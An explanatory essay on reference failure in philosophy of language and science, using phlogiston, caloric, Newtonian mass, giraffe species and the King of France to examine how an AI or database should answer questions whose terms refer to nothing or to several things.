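# When a better theory has no place for the words in a question: reference failure and what an AI should answer

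## What does it mean for a word to fail to refer?

A word refers to the thing, kind or quantity it picks out, which is called its referent. "Kyoto" refers to a city, "gold" to a kind of metal, and "temperature" to a quantity. "Santa Claus" has no referent, but it fits into a sentence the same way "Barack Obama" does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) counts it as a proper name because it at least purports to refer to someone. When a word, as people use it, picks out nothing, philosophers call this reference failure.

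The name "Santa Claus" causes little trouble, since the adults who use it know that he doesn't exist. The harder cases come from science. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from anything that burns. They argued about it and made predictions with it, and as far as they could tell, the word referred to a real substance, just as "gold" does. Then a better theory replaced theirs. When someone uses the old theory's words to ask a question of someone who holds the new one, the question may have no straightforward true answer, even though neither person has been careless.

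### Some vocabulary

A general word such as "giraffe" applies to many things, and its extension is the set of all those things. The extension of "unicorn" is empty. The extension of a quantity word such as "temperature" is the whole pairing of bodies with numbers on some scale. Anyone who asks a "how much" question assumes that the quantity exists and has a value for the object they are asking about. Lacking a quantity is different from having a value of zero. The number seven, for example, has no temperature, not a temperature of zero degrees.

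A theoretical term is a word that a theory introduces for something nobody observes directly, such as "electron" or "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) says that such a term refers to something beyond unaided perception and gets its meaning from the laws of the theory. For example, "force" gets its meaning from Newton's laws, and every method of finding the force on a body relies on some law of mechanics. The philosopher David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), instead defined theoretical terms as those a theory introduces at a given stage in the history of science, and old terms as those people already understood. Lewis's distinction is useful here because real questions mix the two kinds. In a question about the phlogiston in a log, "phlogiston" is a theoretical term, while "log" is an old term that people can still use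 after the theory changes.

By 1810 the Encyclopaedia Britannica described phlogiston as a principle that nobody could show unmixed with other matter, and that chemists seemed to have accepted merely to explain phenomena they could not explain otherwise. Once somebody explains the phenomena without such a term, we lose the main reason to suppose that it refers to anything.

The ontology of a theory is the list of kinds of thing that exist if the theory is true. Demons belong to the ontology of demonology and electrons to that of modern physics. An AI system's ontology is the kinds of thing represented in its world model, the internal picture of the world it uses to predict and to answer. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, distinguishes two ways such a model can change. The system may change its belief about whether a particular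 dog, Fido, exists, or it may come to believe that there are no such things as dogs and drop the whole class. Only the second is a change of ontology, and successor theories that make such changes cause problems for questions asked in the old terms.

### Nothing there, too many things there, or something else wrong

A word can go wrong in several ways, and people easily run them together.

People once blamed demons for seizures and delusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit. The notion of a demon is too far from anything we now believe exists, so the word "demon" refers to nothing.

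The word "light," by contrast, referred to something real even when earlier physicists were wrong about much about it. Their successors identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation, and no one concluded that light had never existed.

A word may also have several candidate referents in the better theory, each of which it might equally well pick out. This differs from ordinary ambiguity, which the speaker can resolve. If two men are called Boris and someone remarks that Boris likes to party, a listener can ask which one they mean. Newton could not have said which quantity he meant by "mass", because he thought there was only one. Relativity has two that fit much of what he said: proper mass, which is the same at every speed, and relativistic mass, which grows as a body moves faster. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that no fact settles which of them Newtonians meant,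 and that their word "partially refers" to both, as Michael Devitt reports in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998).

Vagueness is milder. A vague word has borderline cases. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses, a man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no amount of measuring will settle it. The speaker cannot settle it by decree either, as one can with an ambiguous word. Still, "tall" clearly applies to plenty of people, and an answerer faced with a borderline case can simply give the man's height. With "mass" the rival candidates are separate, well-defined quantities, whereas the heights of men run on without a break. (The contrast is less clean than it looks. Supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, treats a vague word as having many permissible sharpenings, which makes it resemble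 a word with many candidates.)

These cases differ from words that science merely has no use for. "Weed" refers to real plants. Botanists do without the category because it groups unrelated kinds by what gardeners dislike, but it would be false to tell a gardener that there are no weeds. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has made a similar case about "emotion", which he argues covers three quite different sorts of mental state. A word's absence from the best theory is therefore weak evidence that it refers to nothing.

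Philosophers mostly disagree about where misdescription ends and reference failure begins. Did people who spoke of Zeus's thunderbolts refer to lightning and attach a false story to it, or did they refer to nothing? On a strict view, a term refers only to what fits its users' description, so a single error makes it fail. "Electron" would have failed each time physicists corrected their account of it. On a more relaxed view, a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it, but then it is hard to see how any term could fail. Sabrina Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, describes the debate as caught between these two faults. Stephen Stich, who once defended the view that beliefs do not exist, came to doubt that anyone could give a principled limit on how wrong a description can be while the term still refers. If he is right,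 some questions about whether a term referred have no determinate answer.

Xiaoqiang Han, writing in the journal *Abstracta*, calls "reference failure" a misnomer because, he argues, a genuine name, one that no description can replace, always names something. His argument concerns proper names and pointing words such as "this". But chemists introduced "phlogiston" with a description, and for any term introduced that way, it seems fair to ask whether anything fits the description.

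### Five questions to test the answers on

Five questions will serve as test cases throughout.

1. **"How much phlogiston does this log contain?"** According to *Phlogiston Theory*, a short history from Michigan Technological University, the theory took every combustible substance to consist of phlogiston and a residue. Chemists held charcoal to be rich in it and copper poor, as Science-Education-Research's *An example of an historical scientific conception* relates, so an asker in 1750 would have expected to hear "a great deal". "None" is the tempting modern reply, but that asker would take it to mean that the log will not burn.

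2. **"How much caloric passes from the stove to the pot?"** Caloric was the weightless fluid that many chemists around 1800 took heat to be. Physics has no such fluid, yet something does pass from the stove to the pot, and anyone with a thermometer and a known weight of water can put a number on it. It is unclear whether that number answers the question or changes the subject.

3. **"What is the mass of this proton at 60% of the speed of light?"** The relativistic mass is the proper mass divided by √(1 − 0.6²), which is 0.8. The two candidates are therefore about 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg and 2.09 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, a quarter apart, and an asker who thinks as Newton did has no reason to prefer either.

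4. **"How many species of giraffe are there?"** In August 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature published IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* (2025) and recognised four: northern, reticulated, Masai and southern, in the list given by Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species*. Zoologists had long counted one species with nine subspecies. New genetic evidence lay behind the change, but the count also depends on what "species" means, and biologists do not agree on that.

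5. **"Does she believe it will rain?"** People answer such questions all day long, by noticing an umbrella or by asking her. Eliminative materialists hold that a mature science of the mind will contain nothing with the properties that people ascribe to beliefs, in which case an ordinary "yes" might be in the same position as "a great deal" of phlogiston.

The questions differ in how much the asker would mind a pedantic reply. Someone heating a pot on the stove doesn't want the history of caloric, but someone calculating a proton's path in an accelerator needs to know which mass the figure stands for.

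### When the answerer is a machine

A person who puts a question to an AI system wants, at a minimum, a true answer. "Answer truly" sounds like a complete instruction. It is a clear one only if the words of the question pick something out in the model from which the system draws its answer. For an ordinary question about, say, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro, the system has to work out which mountain the asker means, find the height in what it knows, and report it without distortion. Rules about honesty bear mostly on the reporting. They give little help when the search for a referent comes back empty, or comes back with two quantities a quarter apart. A system with no wish to deceive could tell the phlogiston asker "none", or "a great deal, in your sense", or that the question has no answer, and each reply has a defence. (Philosophers disagree even on whether a sentence with an empty term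 is false or lacks a truth value altogether.)

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a dictionary from old words to new ones cannot always fix a failure of reference, because for some pairs of theories no such dictionary exists. He held that some central statements of the older theory cannot be expressed in any language adequate to the newer one, and vice versa. This rules out a manual that replaces one string of words with another and always preserves truth. It does not quite rule out what a skilled human translator does, and an AI that can explain at length can do the same.

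How often this difficulty would arise with a very capable AI can only be guessed. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that an advanced system will keep human-like concepts for dogs, tables and people, because there may be no better way to sort such things than by the features humans already use. It expects theoretical concepts to diverge, because physics has replaced its basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed, and a system that surpassed human scientists would presumably continue replacing them. This argument rests on the history of human science, not on experiments. If this forecast holds, an asker and an AI would still share the concepts behind "log" and "stove" but would differ over words like "mass". In the extreme case, called an ontology mismatch, the system's model is not built from human concepts at all.

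Even with current systems and ordinary questions, an answerer has to distinguish a false belief about a thing from the absence of the thing. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether language models decline questions that the documents they are given cannot support. One question is where Jane Smith is buried, when according to the document she is alive in London. Another is how many Model Z cars were sold, when the maker planned the Model Z but never released it. The correct output for both, under the benchmark, is a refusal on the ground of a false premise. That is reasonable for testing whether a model notices the flaw, but a person who wants help needs a different reply in each case.

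Jane Smith exists, but the asker is wrong about her. The answerer can keep her as the subject and correct the mistake by saying that she is alive and lives in London. Follow-up questions about her age or job would still make sense. No Model Z ever reached a buyer, so there are no sales to count and no owners to ask about. A question about how often the cars broke down on the road would fail for the same reason as the first question. The answerer has to drop the Model Z as the subject and say instead that a company planned a car and then abandoned the plan.

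Confusing the two leads to bad answers in both cases. Suppose someone who thinks light is a stream of tiny coloured bodies asks how long it takes to arrive from the sun. The reply "There is no such thing as light" would be false, and he wouldn't learn that the answer is about eight minutes. Suppose someone else asks which demon is causing his brother's seizures. The reply "No demon is causing them" is true, but he could still think that demons cause other people's seizures. He needs to hear that there are no demons, that a seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, and that his brother should see a doctor.

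## What happens to a question when one of its words refers to nothing?

Anyone can understand the sentence "The present King of France is bald", but France has no king, so its subject refers to nobody. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what is wrong with the sentence. The three classic verdicts are that it has no truth value, that it is false, and that the question of its truth does not arise. Which verdict is right affects what an honest answerer can say about the phlogiston in a log.

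### Three verdicts on the King of France

In an 1892 essay, Gottlob Frege separated the sense of a phrase, roughly what a person grasps in understanding it, from its referent. He thought that sentences have both. A sentence's sense is the thought it expresses, and its referent is its truth value. Because the referent of the whole depends on the referents of the parts, a sentence with a part that refers to nothing has a sense but no truth value. Frege's example was "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep". Homer's readers understand the sentence, but if Odysseus never existed, it is neither true nor false.

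Frege also noticed that a claim and its denial can presuppose, or take for granted, the same thing, as the philosopher Stephen Yablo recalls in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*. Take "Whoever discovered the elliptic form of the planetary orbits died in misery". (Kepler discovered it.) Someone who denies this says that whoever discovered it did not die in misery, not that either the discoverer did not die in misery or nobody made the discovery. So both speakers presuppose that there was a discoverer, and this is no part of what the first asserts or the second denies.

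Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, called the sentence about the king "plainly false". He argued that "the King of France" only looks like a name, and that the phrase disappears once one writes out in full what the sentence means. Let Kx stand for "x is now King of France" and Bx for "x is bald". The sentence becomes:

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

The formula means that something is now King of France, nothing else is, and that thing is bald. It is false because nothing is now King of France. No part of the formula stands for the king, so no part of it can fail to refer.

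Russell then had to deal with a puzzle. By the law of excluded middle, either "The King of France is bald" or "The King of France is not bald" must be true. But if we listed all the bald things and then all the things that are not bald, we would not find him on either list. Russell's solution was that "not" can go in two places:

- Narrow scope: ∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ ¬Bx)
- Wide scope: ¬∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

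On the narrow reading, "The king of France is not bald" means that France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false. On the wide reading, it means that it is not the case that France has exactly one king and he is bald, which is true. Only the wide reading is the negation of "The king of France is bald", so the law of excluded middle still holds.

P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that referring is something people do with words on particular occasions. Someone who says today that the King of France is bald has tried to refer to a man and failed, so they have not made a statement that could be true or false. Russell replied in *Mr Strawson on referring* that he had never meant to analyse the state of mind of people who use such sentences. According to *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, he also held that how to use the word "false" here was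 "purely a verbal question". That may be a fair reply from a logician, but someone answering a question has to consider the asker's state of mind, because an answer that is true on Russell's analysis can still leave the asker with a false belief.

Strawson soon found cases that did not fit his verdict. Suppose a man selling something claims that the lodger next door has offered him twice the price, and there is no lodger next door. The buyer can reply "That's false", and it would be a weak defence for the seller to say that the question of truth does not arise. In 1964 Strawson proposed that whether a statement lacks a truth value depends on its topic. Someone who says that the King of France is bald sets out to describe the king, but there is nobody to describe. Someone who says "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the King of France" is describing the exhibition. The exhibition exists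 and the king was not among its visitors, so the statement strikes most people as false.

### From statements to questions

A question is neither true nor false, so none of these verdicts applies to it directly, but it can still have presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presupposition uses the sentence "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which takes for granted that somebody stole them. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" take the same thing for granted. Linguists treat this survival under negation and questioning as a mark of presupposition. Frege defined presupposition only for sentences that can be true or false, but Karttunen, in *Presuppositions*, suggests that Frege would have agreed that "When did Kepler die?" is flawed if Kepler never existed.

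Yablo describes another test. If a friend says "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", it makes sense to answer "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to answer "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport", since the point of the remark was to tell you that.

Suppose someone asks where the phlogiston went when the log burned. Any direct answer, such as "into the air", has phlogiston as its topic. Such an answer is neither true nor false according to Frege and Strawson, and false according to Russell. On all three views, no direct answer is true, so an honest answerer has to object to the question.

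"How much phlogiston does this log contain?" is harder because its topic is the log. Russell replaced an empty name such as "Apollo" with a description ("the sun-god"). "Phlogiston" likewise becomes something like "the substance that escapes from bodies as they burn". "The log contains no phlogiston" then has two readings. On the narrow reading, there is such a substance and this log has none of it, which is false. On the wide reading, it is not the case that there is such a substance and the log contains it, which is true. On Strawson's later view, the statement can also be true, since it describes the log, and phlogiston is not among the things in it.

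"Zero grams" is a worse answer than "no phlogiston", even though the two can seem equivalent. It is naturally read as a measurement, which implies that the log has a phlogiston content whose value is zero. On Russell's analysis, that reading is false. He held that if m − n is defined as the number which added to n gives m, and no such number exists, then every statement that ascribes a property to it is false. Likewise, if phlogiston is not a quantity at all, the log has no phlogiston content that could be zero.

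The table shows what each of four short replies commits the speaker to, and how a believer in phlogiston in 1750 would have interpreted it. The first two replies answer the simpler question "Is there phlogiston in this log?"

| Reply | What it commits the answerer to | What the asker would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Phlogiston exists and the log has some (false) | The log will burn (true) |
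| "No" | On the wide reading, only that the log has no phlogiston in it (true) | The log will not burn (false) |
| "None" | The same as "no" | The log will not burn, though other things contain phlogiston and will |
| "Zero grams" | Phlogiston is a measurable quantity, and this log's value is zero (false) | The log will not burn, and somebody has checked |

The asker ends up wrong about the fire if he is told "no" or "none", even though both replies are true, and right about it if he is told "yes", which is false. "None" is true only on the wide reading, and the asker has no reason to hear it that way because he has never doubted that phlogiston exists.

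Robert Stalnaker's account of presupposition explains why the asker hears "none" as he does. Under Stalnaker's 1974 definition, which *Presupposition Triggers and Presumptive Interpretation* repeats, a person presupposes something when he takes it for granted and assumes that the others in the conversation do too. These shared assumptions are their common ground. They leave open a range of ways the world might be, and each new statement narrows that range. When the asker hears "none", he rules out the possibilities in which this log contains phlogiston but keeps those in which other things contain it, since nobody has questioned them. The real world, which contains no phlogiston, was never in his range. Yablo compares the result to trying to help someone find Sicily by telling him that, as between North and South Dakota, it is in the North.

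A false presupposition does not always make a conversation useless. Stalnaker imagined two people debating whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary for President, when the candidates are actually Nixon and Muskie. They have wasted their time if they wanted to decide how to vote, but the mistake hardly matters if they wanted to compare the characters of Daniels and O'Leary. Likewise, a man choosing firewood can talk about phlogiston and still come home with good logs, but a chemist who tries to isolate and weigh phlogiston will fail however carefully he works.

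### Why some of these sentences still seem plainly false, or true

Strawson's idea about topics doesn't cover every case. "The King of France is sitting in that chair", said of an empty chair, seems false even though the king is its topic. Holton (2005) gives this example in his teaching notes and describes the alternative that Kai von Fintel developed in *Would you Believe It?* (2004). On von Fintel's view, we judge a sentence with a false presupposition to be false if we would still reject it after coming to believe the presupposition. Someone who became convinced that France had a king would still reject the sentence about the chair, because he could see that the chair was empty, but he would have no grounds for rejecting "The King of France is bald".

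This test separates two phlogiston sentences that Russell's analysis treats alike. Both "This brick is rich in phlogiston" and "This log is rich in phlogiston" wrongly assume that phlogiston exists. The brick sentence has a second error, which even a chemist who believed in phlogiston would reject, because bricks do not burn. Calling both sentences false is correct by Russell's standard, but it doesn't tell the asker which object will burn.

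Yablo tries to say what such a speaker gets across despite the error. He asks what we would have to add to the presupposition to arrive at the sentence. Suppose someone at a party says "The man with the martini is a philosopher", and everybody knows which man she means, though his glass holds water. The presupposition is that he is the one with the martini, so the missing premise is that he is a philosopher. If he is, her remark seems true. The missing premise must also be independent of the presupposition. If it is true, the same reason could have made it true even if the presupposition were false, and if it is false, the same reason could have made it false even if the presupposition were true.

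The chair sentence seems false because it implies that a French king is in this chair, which is empty. An empty chair would make that false even if France had a king. Without the assumption that France has a king, all that remains of "The King of France is bald" is that any kings France has are bald, which is true only because France has none. But what remains of "The King of France is not bald" is that any kings France has are not bald, and that is true for the same reason. The speaker and the person who contradicts him no longer disagree, and Yablo concludes that neither has made a claim. He calls this kind of failure catastrophic and the kind in the chair sentence non-catastrophic.

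A presupposition can also fail because there are too many candidates. Yablo imagines a traveller who finds "The pope slept here" carved on a monastery bed from when there was one pope in Rome and another in Avignon. If both popes slept in the bed, the inscription seems true.

Yablo's method gives different results for the log depending on how much of the old theory counts as presupposed. If the presupposition is only that phlogiston exists, "This log contains phlogiston" leaves no claim, as with the bald king. But if the asker and answerer also take for granted that a body will burn if and only if it contains phlogiston, the missing premise is that the log will burn. That is true, and would be true whatever the correct theory of burning was. So someone in 1750 who called a log rich in phlogiston arguably told his listener something true.

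Yablo might not accept this extension. He doubts that a word for a concrete thing can help make simple sentences seem true when the thing doesn't exist, and he notes that no simple sentence about the King of France seems true. He thinks this is possible mainly for abstract terms such as numerals, because there would be further facts about a real king, such as how much hair he had, that no one can work out from the idea of a French king. Phlogiston, if it existed, would also have had undiscovered properties, but whether the log will burn is not one of them, because chemists built the link with burning into the theory from the start.

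### A database that corrected its users

Computer scientists met a practical version of this problem in the 1970s, when they began to let people question databases in ordinary English. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), S. Jerrold Kaplan imagined a user who asks which students failed a certain course in the spring of 1977. The system returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed and gets the reply "No", then asks how many passed and gets the reply "Zero". He learns that the university did not give the course that spring only when he asks whether it did. Every reply is correct, but Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling.

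He explained what goes wrong by distinguishing presuppositions from a wider class that he called presumptions. A question presupposes a proposition if every direct answer entails it. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that he takes weekly lessons, because every possible answer, such as "Tuesday," entails that he does. A question presumes a proposition if every direct answer, with at most one exception, entails it. "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" presumes that the banquet served hard liquor. The exception is "zero," which would be true even at a dry banquet. Someone who knew the banquet was dry would already know the answer and have no reason to ask. The listener can therefore infer that the asker believes there was liquor, and answering only "zero" reinforces that belief.

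In this sense, "How much phlogiston does this log contain?" presumes that phlogiston exists, if we give "none" its wide reading. Every answer except "none" entails that phlogiston exists. "None" can therefore be true even though there is no phlogiston, and still reinforce the asker's mistaken belief that there is.

Kaplan built a system, CO-OP, that looked for false assumptions in users' questions. It turned a question such as "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" into a graph of four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. If the search found nothing, CO-OP ran each smaller connected part of the graph as its own query to check whether that part was also empty. This question has nine such parts, from "students" alone to "Fs in Linguistics courses". If the database held no linguistics courses, CO-OP would reply "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None".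 The longer reply implies the shorter one, so the user still gets an answer to the original question.

For the phlogiston question, the matching reply would be "There is no phlogiston", which is better than "none" because it removes the false belief that other things contain phlogiston. But it doesn't tell the asker whether his log will burn, and he may well still think that a log without phlogiston can't. CO-OP inferred what a user presumed from the wording of the question alone, so Kaplan could move it from one database to another without adding knowledge about each new subject. The wording of the phlogiston question doesn't include the link between phlogiston and burning, so an answerer has to know the old theory to see that the reply could mislead.

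Later researchers tried to take such beliefs into account. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) traces much of this work to Aravind Joshi and Bonnie Webber. Joshi strengthened the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should say only what they believe to be true. He added that they should also avoid saying anything that may imply to the listener something they believe to be false. In an example of Webber's, a user who thinks that most associate professors have tenure asks whether Sam is an associate professor. If Sam is one but has no tenure, the cooperative reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." By the same rule, an answerer who tells the man of 1750 that there is no phlogiston should add that the log will burn.

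In both CO-OP and Webber's example, it is clear what the user's words refer to. CO-OP's lexicon linked the word "course" to a set of records in the database. "Phlogiston" has no such entry, so before an answerer can say that phlogiston doesn't exist, somebody has to decide that the word didn't refer to anything in modern chemistry.

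## What settles what a word refers to, the speaker's beliefs or the world?

Few people think "phlogiston" was an early name for oxygen, even though oxygen takes part in almost every fire and the chemists who believed in phlogiston spent decades studying fire. Explaining why they are right requires an account of what ties a word to its referent. Descriptivists hold that a word refers to whatever fits the beliefs its users associate with it. Causal theorists hold that it refers to whatever people attached it to when they introduced it, even if most of what they believed about that thing was false.

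### Defining a word by its theory

A theory that introduces a new word also describes the thing the word is supposed to name, so descriptivism suits theoretical terms well. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its new words, and Lewis turned this into a way of defining them in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. Here is a much simplified phlogiston theory to try it on:

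> Phlogiston is a substance that every combustible body contains. It leaves the body during burning, and a flame in a closed jar goes out once the air can't absorb any more of it.

Replace "phlogiston" with the variable x throughout and call the result T(x). The old words, such as "body" and "flame", keep their ordinary meanings. Then say that something fits:

∃x T(x)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It has the same consequences for flames and jars as the original, although the word "phlogiston" no longer occurs in it. Finally, let the word name the one thing that fits:

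phlogiston = the x such that T(x)

When a theory introduces several new words, we replace each one with a variable. The words then refer, in order, to the members of the one series of things that fits the whole theory. Physicists can therefore define "electron" and "nucleus" together without circularity.

If exactly one thing fits the theory, the word refers to it. If nothing fits, the word refers to nothing, which is Lewis's verdict on "phlogiston". Lewis held in 1970 that the word also refers to nothing if several things fit, because any choice among them would be arbitrary. By that rule, if proper mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's theory equally well, his word "mass" referred to nothing. That is hard to believe, because astronomers used the word to predict the return of comets.

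Applied strictly, the method implies that a word refers to nothing if even one sentence in its theory is false. Lewis suggested that a word might instead name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, if it comes near enough. He thought nothing comes near enough in the case of phlogiston. Oxygen certainly doesn't, because fire consumes it rather than releasing it, and a flame in a closed jar dies from too little oxygen, not too much. But Lewis didn't say how near is near enough, and cutting the theory down to its safest claims brings the opposite risk, that too many things will fit it.

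The method also needs a list of the claims that define a word, and scientists rarely write one. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that this makes most definitions imprecise but argues that the imprecision is usually harmless. Suppose everyone agrees that three claims belong to the definition of "atom": atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own kind, and the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. Nobody has settled whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition. This makes no difference, because the three claims already pick out one sort of thing, and it has a nucleus. In general, a word has a definite referent if the claims that certainly define it fit only one thing, and that thing also fits all the claims that perhaps define it.

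The same reasoning covers two speakers with different definitions. A chemist may treat the nucleus as part of what "atom" means while a child has never heard of it, and both refer to atoms. So an AI doesn't need to know exactly how an asker defines a word if every plausible definition picks out the same thing. It also doesn't have to believe the asker's theory to use a word in the asker's sense. Someone who says there is no phlogiston can use the word to mean what believers in phlogiston meant, namely whatever fits the theory, if anything does.

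An imprecise definition causes problems when the claims that definitely belong to it fit several things, as Papineau thinks happened with "gene" and "mass". It also causes problems when those claims fit one thing, but other claims that might belong to the definition would exclude it. His example of this is "belief". Suppose it is unsettled whether beliefs must, by definition, have a certain internal causal structure, and suppose the relevant brain states turn out to lack that structure, though Papineau doubts they do. Then it would be indeterminate whether "believe" in "Does she believe it will rain?" refers to anything.

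### Words attached by naming

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people often refer to things they cannot describe, or describe wrongly. Most people know of Richard Feynman only as a famous physicist at Caltech. That description fits Murray Gell-Mann equally well, but when they say "Feynman" they mean Feynman. Someone who thinks lithium is a gas is still talking about lithium, and is wrong about it, rather than talking about some other element that is a gas.

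Hoefer and Martí, in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, find the same thing in science. The first Europeans to name platinum could not have described it in a way that ruled out palladium, but they had platinum in their hands and meant that. Early dinosaur researchers described *Megalosaurus* as an amphibious four-footed animal up to 22 metres long, but it lived on land, walked on two legs and grew to about six metres. J. J. Thomson, who won a Nobel Prize in 1906 for his work on the electron, would have said that electrons always have definite positions and are not at all wave-like. Physicists now reject both claims.

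A descriptivist can answer that Thomson also believed some true things about electrons, such as that they carry a fixed negative charge, and that these were the beliefs that mattered. Hoefer and Martí object that these beliefs are easy to pick out seventy years later. For them to have fixed what the word referred to, Thomson and his colleagues must have treated them as central at the time, and it is far from clear that they did.

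Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that a word's use starts with something like a baptism. Somebody points to a lump of metal and says, "Let's call this sort of thing gold." From then on, "gold" refers to whatever has the same internal make-up as the sample. Other people learn the word from the namer and pass it on, and each refers to gold as long as they intend to use the word as their source did, even if they can't recognise gold. Even the namer could be wrong about its colour, if a trick of the light made it look yellow.

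Putnam (1973) supported this with a thought experiment directed at two assumptions that philosophers had long held together: that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in the same state of mind must refer to the same things. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ (Middlebury Prism, *What is the meaning of "meaning"?*). It looks and tastes like water, and Twin Earthians call it "water". Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every thought and feeling. But Oscar's word "water" has H₂O in its extension and his double's has XYZ, so psychological state does not determine extension (deRosset 2022).

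Putnam imagined both planets in 1750, when nobody on either knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. He held that the two words already referred to different liquids. If he was right, a speaker can refer to something whose nature neither he nor anyone he could ask yet knows. Philosophers call the general view externalism. Noam Chomsky, among others, rejects it, so the philosopher Sarah Sawyer overstates the agreement when she says, "We're all externalists now" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025).

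McDowell points out in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* that even Kuhn, whom most commentators read as a descriptivist, called this analysis of reference "a great advance". Kuhn argued that translation between theories fails because the kinds named in one may only partly overlap with those named in the other, so neither theory can simply add the other's words to its own. But he thought a reader could learn the old vocabulary as one learns a foreign language, without translating it.

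### What exactly did the namer name?

The causal account seems to imply that a word can't fail to refer, because something always causes the phenomena that lead people to coin it. If "phlogiston" named whatever causes burning, it named oxygen. "How much phlogiston does this log contain?" would then have a true answer, since a dry log is more than two-fifths oxygen by weight. But iron rust, also rich in oxygen, would then be rich in phlogiston, whereas the chemists who used the word held that rusting drives phlogiston out. Papineau adds that "spirit possession" would refer to psychological disturbance.

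Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues against Michael Devitt, who had developed the causal theory in most detail. Devitt wrote that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use, and later suggested that these must be *appropriate* aspects. Cummiskey replies that without some test of what is appropriate, the claim that our theories' terms refer is trivial, because it would be true of any theory.

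Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, thinks that such critics misrepresent Kripke's theory. In that theory, the causal chain links later users of a word to earlier ones, but it need not link the word to whatever prompted people to coin it. Kripke also allowed people to introduce a name with a description alone, and a description can fail to fit anything. He thought that "Jack the Ripper" meant something like "the man who committed all or most of these murders". If each victim had a different killer, there was no Jack the Ripper. Raatikainen treats "phlogiston" in the same way, as short for a description. This answers the objection, but it concedes that descriptivism is right about how theoretical terms get their reference when they are introduced.

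Pointing to a sample doesn't avoid descriptions either, because every sample belongs to many kinds. An animal in front of the namer may be a Siberian tiger, a tiger, a feline and a mammal. If he says "Let's call this sort of thing a tiger", pointing at the animal doesn't settle which sort he means. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because he could be naming the animal *as* a tiger or *as* a mammal. Devitt and Kim Sterelny conceded that the namer must have some general category in mind, such as "animal", though people who later borrow the word need not. This concession is smaller than it sounds, because "animal" is much broader than a description that only tigers fit. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because felines and mammals are animals too.

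The difficulty is worse for unobservable things. Hao adapts a story from the philosopher Berent Enç about a gardener who finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning his teacup is broken. Unless he has some idea of the culprit, from teeth marks or footprints, he has no reason to say that Snowwhite did or didn't break it. Hao thinks the gardener hasn't yet named anything.

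### How wrong may the description be?

Most philosophers of science who accept this look for a rule that allows for Thomson's mistakes about the electron but not for the mistakes about phlogiston. Under Putnam's "principle of the benefit of the doubt", when speakers introduce a term with a description that fits nothing, we should assume that they would have accepted reasonable corrections to it. The physicist Niels Bohr described electrons wrongly in his early theory of the atom and later corrected himself, so his early word "electron" referred to electrons. But making "phlogiston" refer to oxygen would require unreasonable corrections to its description. Hao agrees with both verdicts but objects that Putnam gives no way to tell reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones.

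Stathis Psillos's causal descriptivism gives a more definite test. In the version he published in 2012, a term t, introduced to explain some phenomena Φ, refers to x if and only if

x causes Φ, and D(x),

where D describes how x is supposed to bring Φ about. Oxygen does help to cause burning. But it doesn't do so by leaving the fuel, so it fails the description and "phlogiston" doesn't refer to it. Psillos saw that everything now depends on how much goes into D. With too much detail nothing will satisfy it, and with too little almost anything might. He trusted scientists to strike the balance, because they generally take care to say enough to identify what they mean and no more.

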